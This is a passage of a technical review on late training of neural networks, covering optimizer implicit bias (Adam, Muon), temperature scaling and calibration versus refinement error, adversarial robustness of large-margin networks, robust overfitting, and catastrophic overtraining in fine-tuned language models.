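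Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix stretches its inputs by factors, called singular values, that can differ by direction. Muon keeps the gradient matrix's directions but sets every nonzero singular value to 1, so weak and strong directions get steps of equal size. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) show that Muon favors a large margin relative to the spectral norm, here the largest singular value in any of the weight matrices. They also show that Adam with ε = 0 favors a large max-norm margin in the same networks.

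Both theorems concern two-class problems and infinitely small steps, and they come with further conditions:

- The network must be smooth and homogeneous, which rules out ordinary ReLU units.
- The learning rate must fall fast enough, faster than 1/√t in a two-layer network, but its sum over time must be infinite.
- The direction of the weights must converge to one with a positive margin. The proof assumes this instead of establishing it.
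- The limit is only a KKT point, which need not have the largest margin.

Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell odd from even digits in 2,048 MNIST images. Muon reached the largest spectral margin, normalized gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, and Adam and a simpler sign-based method reached the largest max-norm margins. The pattern also held for ReLU networks, which the proof doesn't cover.

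### What small batches change

Earlier work showed that for plain gradient descent on linear models, small batches leave the limit unchanged if the learning rate is low enough. Small batches can more easily change the limit of sign-based methods and Muon, because these methods discard the size of each batch's gradient before the batches can average out. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) gives an example with two training points that a line can separate, (1, −0.5) in class 1 and (0.5, −1) in class 2. If a sign-based method without momentum starts at zero and sees one point at a time, each step moves the weights forward or backward along (1, −1). All weights in that direction put both points in the same class, so the method never classifies both correctly, whatever the learning rate or the order of the points.

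Momentum helps by averaging the gradients before the optimizer discards their size. The paper proves that the method then approaches a margin that falls short of the largest one by at most

2(1 − β)k(k² − 1)R,

where β is the momentum parameter, k is the number of batches per epoch and R is a bound on the size of the inputs. The largest possible margin is at most 2R. With ten batches per epoch, the guarantee is therefore empty unless β is above about 0.999. In practice less momentum was enough, and a simulation with ten batches came close to the largest margin at β = 0.99. Variance reduction, which corrects each batch's gradient with an occasional gradient from the full dataset, restores the full-batch limit for any batch size, but convergence is slower.

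### Muon on noisy labels

A larger margin of the kind Muon favors can also mean a worse classifier. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) studies an idealized Muon without momentum on a linear model trained on data with some flipped labels. Each input is a matrix containing a signal shared by its class and a "shortcut" unique to that example, like one altered pixel in a photograph. The shortcuts let the model memorize wrong labels but are useless on new data.

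Whether Muon or gradient descent does better depends on how the shortcuts are arranged. In a simulation with 100 examples and a 45% chance of a flipped label, both methods fitted every training label after one step. When all the shortcuts lay in a single column of the matrix, Muon's final classifier was almost perfect on new data, while gradient descent's was close to chance. When the shortcuts were spread across many directions, gradient descent did much better than Muon.

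Braun and colleagues also prove that further training with idealized Muon can make the model worse when the shortcuts are spread out. Muon's first step gives the shared signal and the shortcuts equal strength, so the model can fit the flipped labels and still predict well. As training continues, the shortcuts keep their full strength but the signal weakens. For the values in the simulation, the paper's leading-order formula gives a final signal strength of about 0.003, compared with 1 after the first step. Meanwhile, the spectral margin approaches its maximum, so an engineer who judged progress by that margin would keep training while the test error rose.

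## Whether late training only inflates confidence or also loses information

Growing logits make a network more confident on new data, including on its mistakes. If only the scale changes, an engineer can repair the probabilities after training by dividing all the logits by one number. But late training might also damage the network's ranking of inputs by uncertainty. Suppose a network was once more confident about a clear photograph of a cat than about a blurry one, and now gives both the same logits. Rescaling can't restore the difference, because it will still give both photographs the same confidence.

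### Repairing the scale with one number

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p = softmax(z/T).

With logits (8, 0), a network is 99.97% confident in the first class. Dividing the logits by T = 4 gives (2, 0), which lowers the confidence to 88% but leaves the predicted class the same. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out examples.

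Guo and colleagues tested the method in 2017 on image and text classifiers. The table shows some of their results.

| Dataset | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| 20 News (news articles) | Deep averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% |
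| Reuters (news articles) | Deep averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

More flexible corrections did little better, or much worse. When Guo and colleagues fitted a separate factor for each class, the factors came out almost equal. A full matrix of factors overfitted the held-out data and raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.49%. Both results suggest that most of the miscalibration was an error in overall scale. In one CIFAR-100 run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose, so the network's decisions improved even though its probabilities got worse.

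But a low ECE doesn't show that a network's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 90.76% before temperature scaling and 89.15% after it. Even choosing the temperature on the test set raised the AUROC only to 90.88%.

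With two classes, temperature scaling can't change this ranking, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. With more classes, it can reorder some inputs. For example, at T = 1 the logits (3, 0, 0) give 91% confidence and (2.2, 0, −20) give 90%, but at T = 4 they give 51% and 63%. Such reordering isn't aimed at separating correct answers from wrong ones, so there is no reason to expect it to help.

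### Calibration error and refinement error

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, split the expected loss on new data into a part that recalibration can remove and a part that it can't. For a classifier f,

refinement error = min_g Loss(g(f)),

calibration error = Loss(f) − min_g Loss(g(f)),

where g can be any function that turns the classifier's output into new probabilities. The best g replaces each output with the true class frequencies among the inputs that receive it. Since g has access only to the output, it can't separate two inputs with the same output. The split holds for cross-entropy and for any other loss that is lowest, on average, when the predicted probabilities are the true ones.

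Suppose half the inputs in a two-class problem are easy and half are hard. Networks A and B both classify 90% of the easy inputs and 60% of the hard ones correctly. A's confidence is 99.9% on easy inputs and 77% on hard ones, while B's is 75% on every input.

| Network | Loss | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as trained | 0.703 | 0.204 | 0.499 |
| A with T = 3 | 0.499 | 0 | 0.499 |
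| B | 0.562 | 0 | 0.562 |

A temperature of 3 changes A's confidences to 90% and 60%, which removes the calibration error. B has an ECE of zero without correction, but its outputs don't show which inputs are hard. A's loss after the correction is therefore lower than B's, although both networks make the same number of mistakes.

Berta and colleagues also study a linear model in which one temperature is always enough. The inputs come from two equally common Gaussian clusters with the same shape, centered at opposite points. Two numbers describe the classifier:

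- The expertise level, a, depends only on the direction of the weights. The error rate is Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
- The confidence level, c, is the length of the weights, measured relative to the spread of the inputs.

The refinement error depends only on a, and the calibration error is zero when c = a. A classifier with a = 2 misclassifies 15.9% of new inputs. If further training raises c to 6 without changing a, dividing the weights by 3 brings c to 2 and removes the calibration error. If training lowers a, the direction of the weights has become worse, and changing the temperature cannot correct it.

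### Which error reaches its minimum first

Berta and colleagues tracked both errors while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The calibration error reached its minimum first, and the refinement error was still falling after the total validation loss reached its minimum. Stopping at the lowest loss therefore gave a network with neither the best calibration nor the best refinement. They trained without weight decay to make the effect more visible.

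In their explanation, once a network classifies every training example correctly, it is calibrated on those examples only if its confidence is close to 100%. That confidence is too high on new inputs, where the network still makes mistakes. Meanwhile, the features or the decision boundary can keep improving, which lowers the refinement error.

The refinement error can also reach its minimum before the calibration error. Berta and colleagues worked out both errors for logistic regression with an L2 penalty, where weakening the penalty has much the same effect as training longer. When most input features were about equally informative, the calibration error reached its minimum first in nearly every case, as in their image experiments. When a few informative features were hidden among many poor ones, the refinement error usually reached its minimum first, after which further training makes the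 outputs less informative. The researchers suggest that this may apply to some problems in genomics and the study of tissue samples.

### Choosing when to stop

The practical advice is to fit a temperature on the validation set after every epoch and keep the epoch where the validation loss with that temperature is lowest. Berta and colleagues compared this rule with two common ones over 300 epochs of training. The table gives each rule's test loss after temperature scaling, averaged over ten runs.

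| Network and dataset | Stop at lowest validation loss | Stop at highest validation accuracy | Stop at lowest corrected validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

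Stopping at the lowest corrected loss was best or tied for best in all six cases, but it lowered the test loss by at most about 4% compared with stopping at the lowest raw loss. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 73.2% when stopping on the raw loss and 73.0% on the corrected loss, so the gain there came from better probabilities, not fewer mistakes. On tables of numerical and categorical data, the advantage became clear only with about 10,000 examples or more. With fewer, the validation set was too small to choose the epoch reliably.

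This gives a more precise rule than Soudry and colleagues' advice to watch the validation error instead of the validation loss. If the raw loss is rising while the corrected loss is still falling, the network is becoming overconfident but its outputs are becoming more informative, so training should continue. A rise in the corrected loss is a reason to stop. In Wu and colleagues' simulation of early stopping, for example, the error rate on new data rose late in training, and changing the temperature cannot lower an error rate.

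The rule may matter less for pretraining language models than for fine-tuning them. Berta and colleagues cite evidence that models which see most of their data only once are often well calibrated, and that fine-tuning for several epochs can worsen their calibration. But Durai (2025), in *Phases of Uncertainty*, found that GPT-2, an early language model, became more overconfident late in training. The models started with low confidence and fairly good calibration, which later worsened as their confidence rose, especially on text unlike the training data, so the final checkpoint wasn't always the most reliable. A worse ECE doesn't show whether a single temperature could have corrected the later checkpoints' calibration.

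### Why calibration improves on training data but not on test data

Morosini and colleagues proved that larger margins force the ECE on the training set toward zero once every training example is classified correctly. In that case accuracy is 100% in every bin, so the ECE is simply the average gap between the network's confidence and 1. Let m be an example's margin over the strongest competitor, K the number of classes and

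S = Σ_{j≠t} exp(z_j − z_t),

where t is the correct class. The confidence is 1/(1 + S), so the gap is S/(1 + S). The strongest competitor contributes e^−m to S and no other class contributes more, so S lies between e^−m and (K−1)e^−m. Since m is positive, 1 + S is also at most K. Averaging over the training set gives

Q/K ≤ ECE ≤ (K−1)Q,

where Q is the average of e^−m. If there are ten classes and every margin is 10, the training ECE is between 0.0000045 and 0.00041.

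For new data, Morosini and colleagues prove only an upper bound. It has the same form, but uses robust margins, which allow for small changes to the input. A misclassified input has a margin of zero or less, so its term in the average Q is at least 1. With ten classes, the bound therefore exceeds 1, the highest possible ECE, when the network misclassifies more than a ninth of the inputs. The networks in their main comparison misclassified about 15% to 25% of the test images, so the bound does not limit their test ECE.

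Larger logits shrink e^−m for correct answers but increase it for mistakes. Only the test set still contains mistakes, which may be why calibration can improve on the training set while worsening on the test set.

Muon was the clearest case in the experiments. On CIFAR-10 it produced unusually large training margins and a training ECE near zero, while the test ECE stayed high. Morosini and colleagues also compared ECE with the sharpness of the loss during training. On the test set, the correlation between the two was 0.97 under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but only 0.15 under AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and −0.10 under Muon. On the training set, it was at least 0.63 for all three optimizers.

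Morosini and colleagues argue that a large margin at a training image is of little use if a slight change to the image destroys it. Their proposed loss, CalMO, adds two penalties to cross-entropy:

L = CE + λ_r KL(p(x) ‖ p(x_adv)) + λ_s ‖∇_x m(x)‖².

The first penalty compares the network's probabilities for an image x with those for x_adv, a slightly altered version chosen to raise the loss. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The second penalty limits how quickly the margin changes with the input. CalMO was tested on a ResNet-20 with four optimizers, including SAM, which favors flat solutions by also lowering the loss at nearby weights.

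| Optimizer | Test ECE, cross-entropy | Test ECE, CalMO | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.081 | 0.056 | 75.2% | 80.1% |
| AdamW | 0.061 | 0.045 | 80.7% | 83.2% |
| Muon | 0.065 | 0.019 | 80.3% | 81.7% |
| SAM | 0.020 | 0.017 | 85.0% | 85.2% |

The gain in accuracy means that CalMO changed more than the scale of the logits. But the comparison doesn't apply temperature scaling to the models trained with either loss, so it can't show how much of the reduction in ECE a single temperature would have achieved. The results are also only indirect evidence about late training, because the runs were short, about 26 passes through the data, and the results come from the best validation step.

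### Compressed features and recalibration

To find damage that temperature scaling can't repair, researchers can compare networks after fitting a temperature to each. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends comparing results with and without temperature scaling, because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends.

Guo and colleagues had reported that more weight decay improved calibration. Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Calibration Bottleneck*, found that measuring ECE after temperature scaling can reverse this conclusion. On CIFAR-100, the raw ECE fell with more weight decay, up to a point, but the ECE after temperature scaling rose. The ECE after scaling also worsened as training went on.

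To locate the problem, the researchers froze a trained network up to a chosen layer, trained a linear classifier on that layer's features, and fitted a temperature to the classifier's outputs. The expected calibration error (ECE) that remained after this temperature scaling fell from the early layers to the middle ones, then rose sharply in the last few, which added little accuracy. In a ResNet-18, classifiers on the 15th and 17th layers differed in average accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points, but the remaining ECE was much higher on the 17th.

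Wang and Zhang attribute the rise to compression, the loss of detail about the input. They trained a second network to reconstruct the original images from each layer's features. Reconstruction became much harder in the same last layers, especially with strong weight decay. Neural collapse would cause a similar loss if it also occurred on new inputs, because a typical cat and a cat that looks like a dog would have nearly the same features, and so nearly the same confidence. Hui and colleagues found that features of test images keep some variation within each class, so any such loss is only partial.

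The symmetric arrangement of classes doesn't by itself determine how confident the model is. Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration*, held the last layer's weights at an exact simplex and varied only their overall size. On CIFAR-10, increasing the size raised confidence but hardly changed accuracy. If collapse does lasting damage to calibration, the shrinking variation within classes is the more likely cause.

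Wang and Zhang's remedy is progressively layer-peeled training (PLP), which freezes the last layers first and then works back toward the input, so the last layers get the least training. The table shows results for one of two architectures, all after temperature scaling.

| Dataset | ECE, standard | ECE, weight decay | ECE, PLP | Loss, standard | Loss, weight decay | Loss, PLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
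| SVHN | 0.44% | 0.77% | 0.55% | 0.166 | 0.182 | 0.161 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.83% | 1.03% | 0.58% | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.165 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.61% | 4.60% | 0.93% | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.43% | 1.66% | 0.96% | 1.99 | 2.06 | 1.82 |

The loss results only partly support the claim that weight decay destroys useful information. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, weight decay raised the recalibrated ECE but lowered the loss. Berta and colleagues use the loss after temperature scaling to estimate the refinement error, so by that measure these networks' outputs were more informative, even though a single temperature calibrated them less well. On SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, both measures got worse, which is more consistent with lost information.

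The results for PLP are more consistent. It lowered the recalibrated loss relative to standard training on all four datasets with both architectures, and raised accuracy in seven of the eight cases. This is good evidence that heavy training of the last layers can make a network's outputs less informative, but weaker evidence that compression is the cause, because freezing layers also changes how the rest of the network learns.

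If a single temperature fits badly but the logits still contain the information, a more flexible correction may recover it. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) proposes setting each input's temperature according to its logit margin. This could correct a network that is overconfident at large margins and underconfident at small ones, but it would still assign identical probabilities to two inputs with identical logits.

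*Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (October 2026) tests a training method meant to make prediction errors more similar on neighboring inputs. Rescaling with a single temperature could achieve much of the ECE advantage of methods that directly lower confidence. But after temperature scaling, neighborhood smoothing still had a lower loss than ordinary cross-entropy in all eleven settings. It also ranked correct answers above mistakes more reliably in all five image settings. So ordinary training can leave a fault that rescaling doesn't fix, although the comparison doesn't show when in training the fault appears.

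Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, simplify Wang and Zhang's idea by training the final layer with a lower learning rate than the rest of the network. This requires no held-out calibration data or extra weights. On three image datasets, their ResNet-101 networks were accurate and well calibrated, and adding separate calibration layers brought little further benefit. The results support training the final layer more slowly, but they don't show that compression is the reason it works.

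### Removing the part of the gradient that only rescales

Prieto and colleagues eliminated the delay in grokking with OrthoGrad, which removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. Removing that part might also limit overconfidence during training.

Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, proves that a simplified version of OrthoGrad converges to a point where the gradient is parallel to the weights, if the loss is smooth and the step size is small enough. At that point, to first order, only rescaling the weights can lower the loss further. The proof doesn't cover the version used in most of the experiments, which also restores each gradient to its original length after removing the component parallel to the weights.

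Hedges trained ResNet-18 networks for 100 epochs on a tenth of CIFAR-10, using 20 random seeds.

| Measure on test images | SGD | OrthoGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.18% | 75.27% |
| Loss | 1.26 | 1.19 |
| ECE | 0.168 | 0.161 |
| Best temperature | 2.80 | 2.66 |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 0.015 | 0.015 |

OrthoGrad made the networks slightly less overconfident. The difference in the best temperature was statistically significant, but the difference in raw ECE was not. After temperature scaling, SGD and OrthoGrad had the same ECE and the same Brier score, a squared-error measure of the probabilities. So in this experiment, fitting a single number after training could provide the same benefit as OrthoGrad. The final weights were almost equally long, at 79.69 for SGD and 79.72 for OrthoGrad, so the lower confidence didn't come from shorter weights overall. In a larger WideResNet,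 tested with five seeds, OrthoGrad reduced raw ECE more clearly, from 0.14 to 0.12.

Hedges also extended training to 1,000 epochs. OrthoGrad was then more accurate than SGD on heavily corrupted images (55% against 51%) but less accurate on clean ones (65.8% against 70.5%). Both clean-image accuracies were below the average of about 75% after 100 epochs. Rescaling all the logits can't change an answer, so inflated confidence doesn't explain the drop. But each long run used only one seed, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

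## Whether a larger margin protects against changed inputs and weights

An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing every pixel too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The attacker needs a larger change when the original image is farther from the classifier's decision boundary, so late training would make a network harder to fool if it moved the boundary away from the data.

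In a linear model, a larger margin eventually protects against changed inputs and weights. The distance from an input x to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖, so the normalized margin is the distance from the boundary to the closest training example. In the earlier example with ŵ = (0.5, 0.5), this distance is √2.

The normalized margin of a deep network measures the output relative to the size of the weights, not the distance from an input to the decision boundary. That distance also depends on how fast the output changes as the input moves. If the margin changes by at most s per unit of distance, an input with margin m is at least m/s from the boundary. Late training increases m, but this guarantee improves only if s grows proportionally more slowly than m.

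### Measured distances in late training

Papyan and colleagues measured the distance to the decision boundary in their 21 combinations of dataset and architecture. For each combination, they used an algorithm called DeepFool to search for the smallest change to each of 100 test images that would alter the network's answer. They divided the length of each change by the length of the image and averaged the results. The average grew during training, mostly after the networks had fitted their training data. Larger logits alone can't explain this growth, because they don't move the boundary.

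From the first epoch with zero training error to the last epoch, the median gain across the 21 combinations was 0.0252 and the mean was 0.2452. The mean is about ten times the median because a minority of the networks account for nearly all of the total gain. The 21 gains add up to about 5.15, and the lower 11 contribute at most 11 × 0.0252, or 0.28, so the other ten gained at least 0.49 on average, about half the image's length. The median, 2.5% of the image's length, is a better guide to what a typical network gained.

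DeepFool also gives only an upper limit on the true distance, since it may miss a smaller change that works. A rise in the measured distance can mean that the boundary moved away or that the search became less effective. This is a known problem. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) note in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that many published defenses had only made gradients less useful to the attacks of the time, and that later attacks broke them.

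A last layer whose weights form a simplex has equal nonzero singular values, so it doesn't amplify noise in the features more in some directions than in others. Papyan and colleagues expected greater robustness for this reason, but an attacker changes the image, and the earlier layers can turn a tiny change in the image into a large change in the features.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained two kinds of network for 400 epochs, long enough for the features of the training images to collapse. Random noise on the scale of 8/255 of a pixel's range hardly disturbed the collapsed features, but an attack limited to 8/255 per pixel made the networks misclassify every image. The features of an attacked image usually landed at a small angle from the point of a wrong class. Su and colleagues call this "cluster leaping".

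The damage seems to build up in the later layers. When Su and colleagues classified attacked images by the nearest class mean in an early layer, they got about 40% right. But the attack targeted the full network, and one that targeted the early layer might have lowered this accuracy further.

These results are compatible with the DeepFool measurements, because the distance to the boundary can grow during late training and still be far too short to stop a standard attack.

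### Why a large margin can come with a fragile network

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that maximizing the margin can itself favor fragile networks. They studied two-layer ReLU networks with bias terms, trained by gradient flow on a two-class problem. The d-dimensional inputs have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another.

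Suppose that d is 10,000, so each input has length 100, and that there are 2,500 exactly perpendicular training examples, half in each class. One way to fit them is to give each example x its own neuron, with input weights 2x/d, a bias of −1 and an output weight of 1 or −1. Each neuron's input, including the bias, is then 1 on its own example and −1 on all the others. Its input weights have length 0.02, so a training example has to move at least 50 before any neuron switches on or off.

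Another way is to use one neuron per class, whose input weights are proportional to the sum of that class's examples.

| Network | Squared length of all the weights | Normalized margin | Change needed to flip an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example | 5,001 | 0.0002 | At least 50 |
| One neuron per class | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2 |

Both networks give every training example a margin of 1. The second has a normalized margin more than 3,000 times larger, because letting examples share a neuron takes much less weight, but an input change at least 25 times smaller can flip its classification. To flip any positive example, an attacker subtracts a small multiple of every positive example and adds the same multiple of every negative one. These 2,500 pieces all push the output in the same direction, but because they are perpendicular, their combined length is only 50 times that of a single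 piece.

The shared network is a simplified stand-in for the one that gradient flow finds, which also uses its bias terms. Vardi and colleagues prove that the real limit has the same weakness. At the KKT point that the weights approach in direction, the input weights of neuron j are

w_j = v_j Σ_i λ_i y_i σ_ij x_i,

where v_j is the neuron's output weight, y_i = ±1 is the label of example i, λ_i is nonnegative, and σ_ij is 1 if the neuron is active on the example and 0 if it isn't. Now let z = η Σ_k y_k x_k for a small positive η. Moving an input by z changes the neuron's input by

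w_j·z = η v_j Σ_i λ_i σ_ij (‖x_i‖² + Σ_{k≠i} y_i y_k x_i·x_k).

The first term in the brackets is d, and the theorem limits the number of examples so that the second term is at most d/3 in size. The bracket is therefore positive, so w_j·z can't have the opposite sign to v_j. This means that subtracting z never raises the input of a neuron with a positive output weight and never lowers the input of one with a negative output weight, so no neuron offsets the effect of the others. The full theorem shows that a z with length of order √(d/m) is enough to flip the classification of all m training examples, if neither class is too small.

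The same z works for every example, up to its sign, and depends only on the training data. An attacker could therefore use it against any network of this type, whatever its width or starting weights.

The main restriction is that there can be at most (d + 1)/(3(M + 1)) examples, where M is the largest absolute inner product between two inputs. For inputs drawn at random from a sphere, this allows only about √d/log d examples. Changes of length about d^(1/4) then flip every answer, while a robust network would withstand changes of order √d. In the paper's experiments, the same kind of shift changed almost all the labels even when there were many more examples than dimensions.

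*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction by studying data that form k clusters. Only the cluster centers have to be nearly perpendicular, so the training set can be any size above roughly k. The limiting network classifies new examples well, but changing those examples by much less than √d flips its answers, even though a robust two-layer network exists. So low test error is not evidence of robustness, even when the classes are far apart.

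Both papers describe where gradient flow ends. They don't show that the network was any more robust when it first fitted the data, so they don't contradict the growth that Papyan and colleagues measured. The outcome also depends on the type of neuron. Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow finds robust classifiers for clustered data if the network uses a polynomial version of ReLU.

### Slow convergence to a robust boundary

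Even when the limit is robust, gradient descent may take a long time to get there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a network with one input and two ReLU neurons,

Φ(x) = [w₁x + b₁]₊ − [w₂x + b₂]₊,

where [a]₊ is the output of a ReLU unit with input a. There are two training points, −1 in the negative class and 1 in the positive class. The most robust boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both. Once each neuron responds to only one of the points, the boundary is at

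x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows as log t. So for almost every starting point with a low enough loss, the distance approaches its best value of 1 only at the rate 1/log t. Earlier proofs of this rate covered linear models.

With w₁ = 2.5, w₂ = −0.5, biases of zero and a step size of 0.05, this network classifies both points correctly before the first step, so the whole run is late training. Solving the update rules approximately gives the following distances.

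| Steps | Boundary x* | Distance to the closer training point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 400 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| More than 10^40 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Training first makes the network less robust, then slowly makes it more robust again. Smorodinsky and colleagues call this recovery prohibitively slow, which is true of the last few percent. In this example, the network has 92% of the best possible distance after a million steps, so little is left to gain. About a tenth of the successful random starts in the paper's setup lead to a numerator at least as large as the one here, and the rest end up closer to the best boundary at the same stage.

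### Robust overfitting

If ordinary training doesn't make a network robust, an engineer can train it on attacked images. This method, adversarial training, minimizes

Σ_i max_δ ℓ(f(x_i + δ), y_i),

where ℓ is the loss, f is the network and δ is any change within a fixed limit. At each step, an attack searches for a δ that gives a high loss, and the network then trains on the altered image. The robust error is the share of images that the network gets wrong under attack.

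Rice and colleagues found that long adversarial training increases robust test error, which is the error on attacked test images. On CIFAR-10, they cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, and robust test error reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first cut. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of the run, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried.

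| Dataset | Limit on the change per pixel | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

When Rice and colleagues limited the total length of the change instead, the rise was smaller on the first three datasets, at 1.2 to 5.7 percentage points, but reached 31.8 points on ImageNet. They marked the turning point by the learning-rate cut, not by zero training error, so some of the rise may have come before the model had fitted the training data.

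None of the explanations tested was sufficient. Smoother learning-rate schedules only spread out the rise in robust test error, and the minimum error was higher. Large networks often generalize better than medium-sized ones, and wider networks did have lower robust test error, but it still rose late in training at every width.

The usual remedies for overfitting didn't beat early stopping either. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 held-out images to decide when to stop gave a robust test error of 46.9%. Training to the end gave 55.2% with an L2 penalty, 49.1% with mixup (blending pairs of images) and 48.8% with cutout (masking part of each image). Only combining early stopping with extra images labeled by an ordinary classifier did clearly better than early stopping alone, lowering the error to 40.2%.

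The choice of stopping time had also distorted comparisons between methods. The robust error reported for TRADES, a newer form of adversarial training, was 43.4%, measured at an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, the error rose to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping matched the reported result.

Neural collapse doesn't explain which networks are robust. In a 2023 study, Su and colleagues continued adversarial training for 400 epochs, until their networks classified all the training images correctly with and without attacks. The features of the clean and attacked images collapsed to the same simplex, with more spread among the attacked ones. The features of test images collapsed less than after ordinary training. Networks trained with TRADES fitted the training data equally well, but their features did not collapse. Since TRADES produces robust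 networks and also suffers from robust overfitting, neither robustness nor robust overfitting requires collapse.

### Changing the weights after training

Engineers often modify a network after training, for example by fine-tuning it on a new task or quantizing it (storing its weights with fewer bits). In a linear model, a large margin protects against changes to the weights too. If the weight vector w becomes w + δ, an example x stays correctly classified as long as ‖δ‖ is below the example's margin divided by ‖x‖.

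Language models seem to behave differently. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of the billion-parameter model OLMo-1B from different points in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, using the learning rate that gave the best result on that task. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Overall, it was no better than a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

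This resembles late training but isn't an instance of it. OLMo-1B was still improving on every test before fine-tuning, and it was far from fitting all of its pretraining data. The curvature of the loss also differs between the two cases. For logistic loss, the second derivative with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. On separable data p approaches 1, so in a linear model the loss becomes flatter as training continues. In text, the next word is often uncertain, so p stays well below 1 for many words however long pretraining lasts.

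The learning rate fell throughout the OLMo run, so the checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in amount of pretraining. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. When they added random noise to the weights, the same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pretraining. With enough noise, the loss on ordinary text first fell and then rose as pretraining got longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave a similar pattern. When they tuned the learning rate for each model, the damage disappeared on some tasks but remained on others, including mathematics and code.

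A two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. It learns the features of its task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If noise with variance γ² then hits each weight, learning feature n changes the expected loss by at least

(2dγ² − σ_n) σ_n,

where σ_n is the strength of the feature and d is the number of dimensions. Learning the feature lowers the loss by σ_n², but it also gives the noise another direction in which to do damage, at a cost of 2dγ²σ_n. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, features weaker than 0.5 do more harm than good once the noise arrives.

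Later researchers identified the learning rate as a possible factor, in addition to the amount of data. A small change Δ in the weights raises the loss by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, so the loss rises more at a sharper solution (one with higher curvature). Gradient descent with step size η tends to keep the largest curvature near 2/η, so lowering the learning rate allows the solution to become sharper. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) examined two models whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and then fell. Sharpness stayed flat until the learning rate fell, then rose steeply. In one of the models, SmolLM3-3B, the drop in general ability after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues say that this evidence is correlational and does not strictly establish the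 cause.

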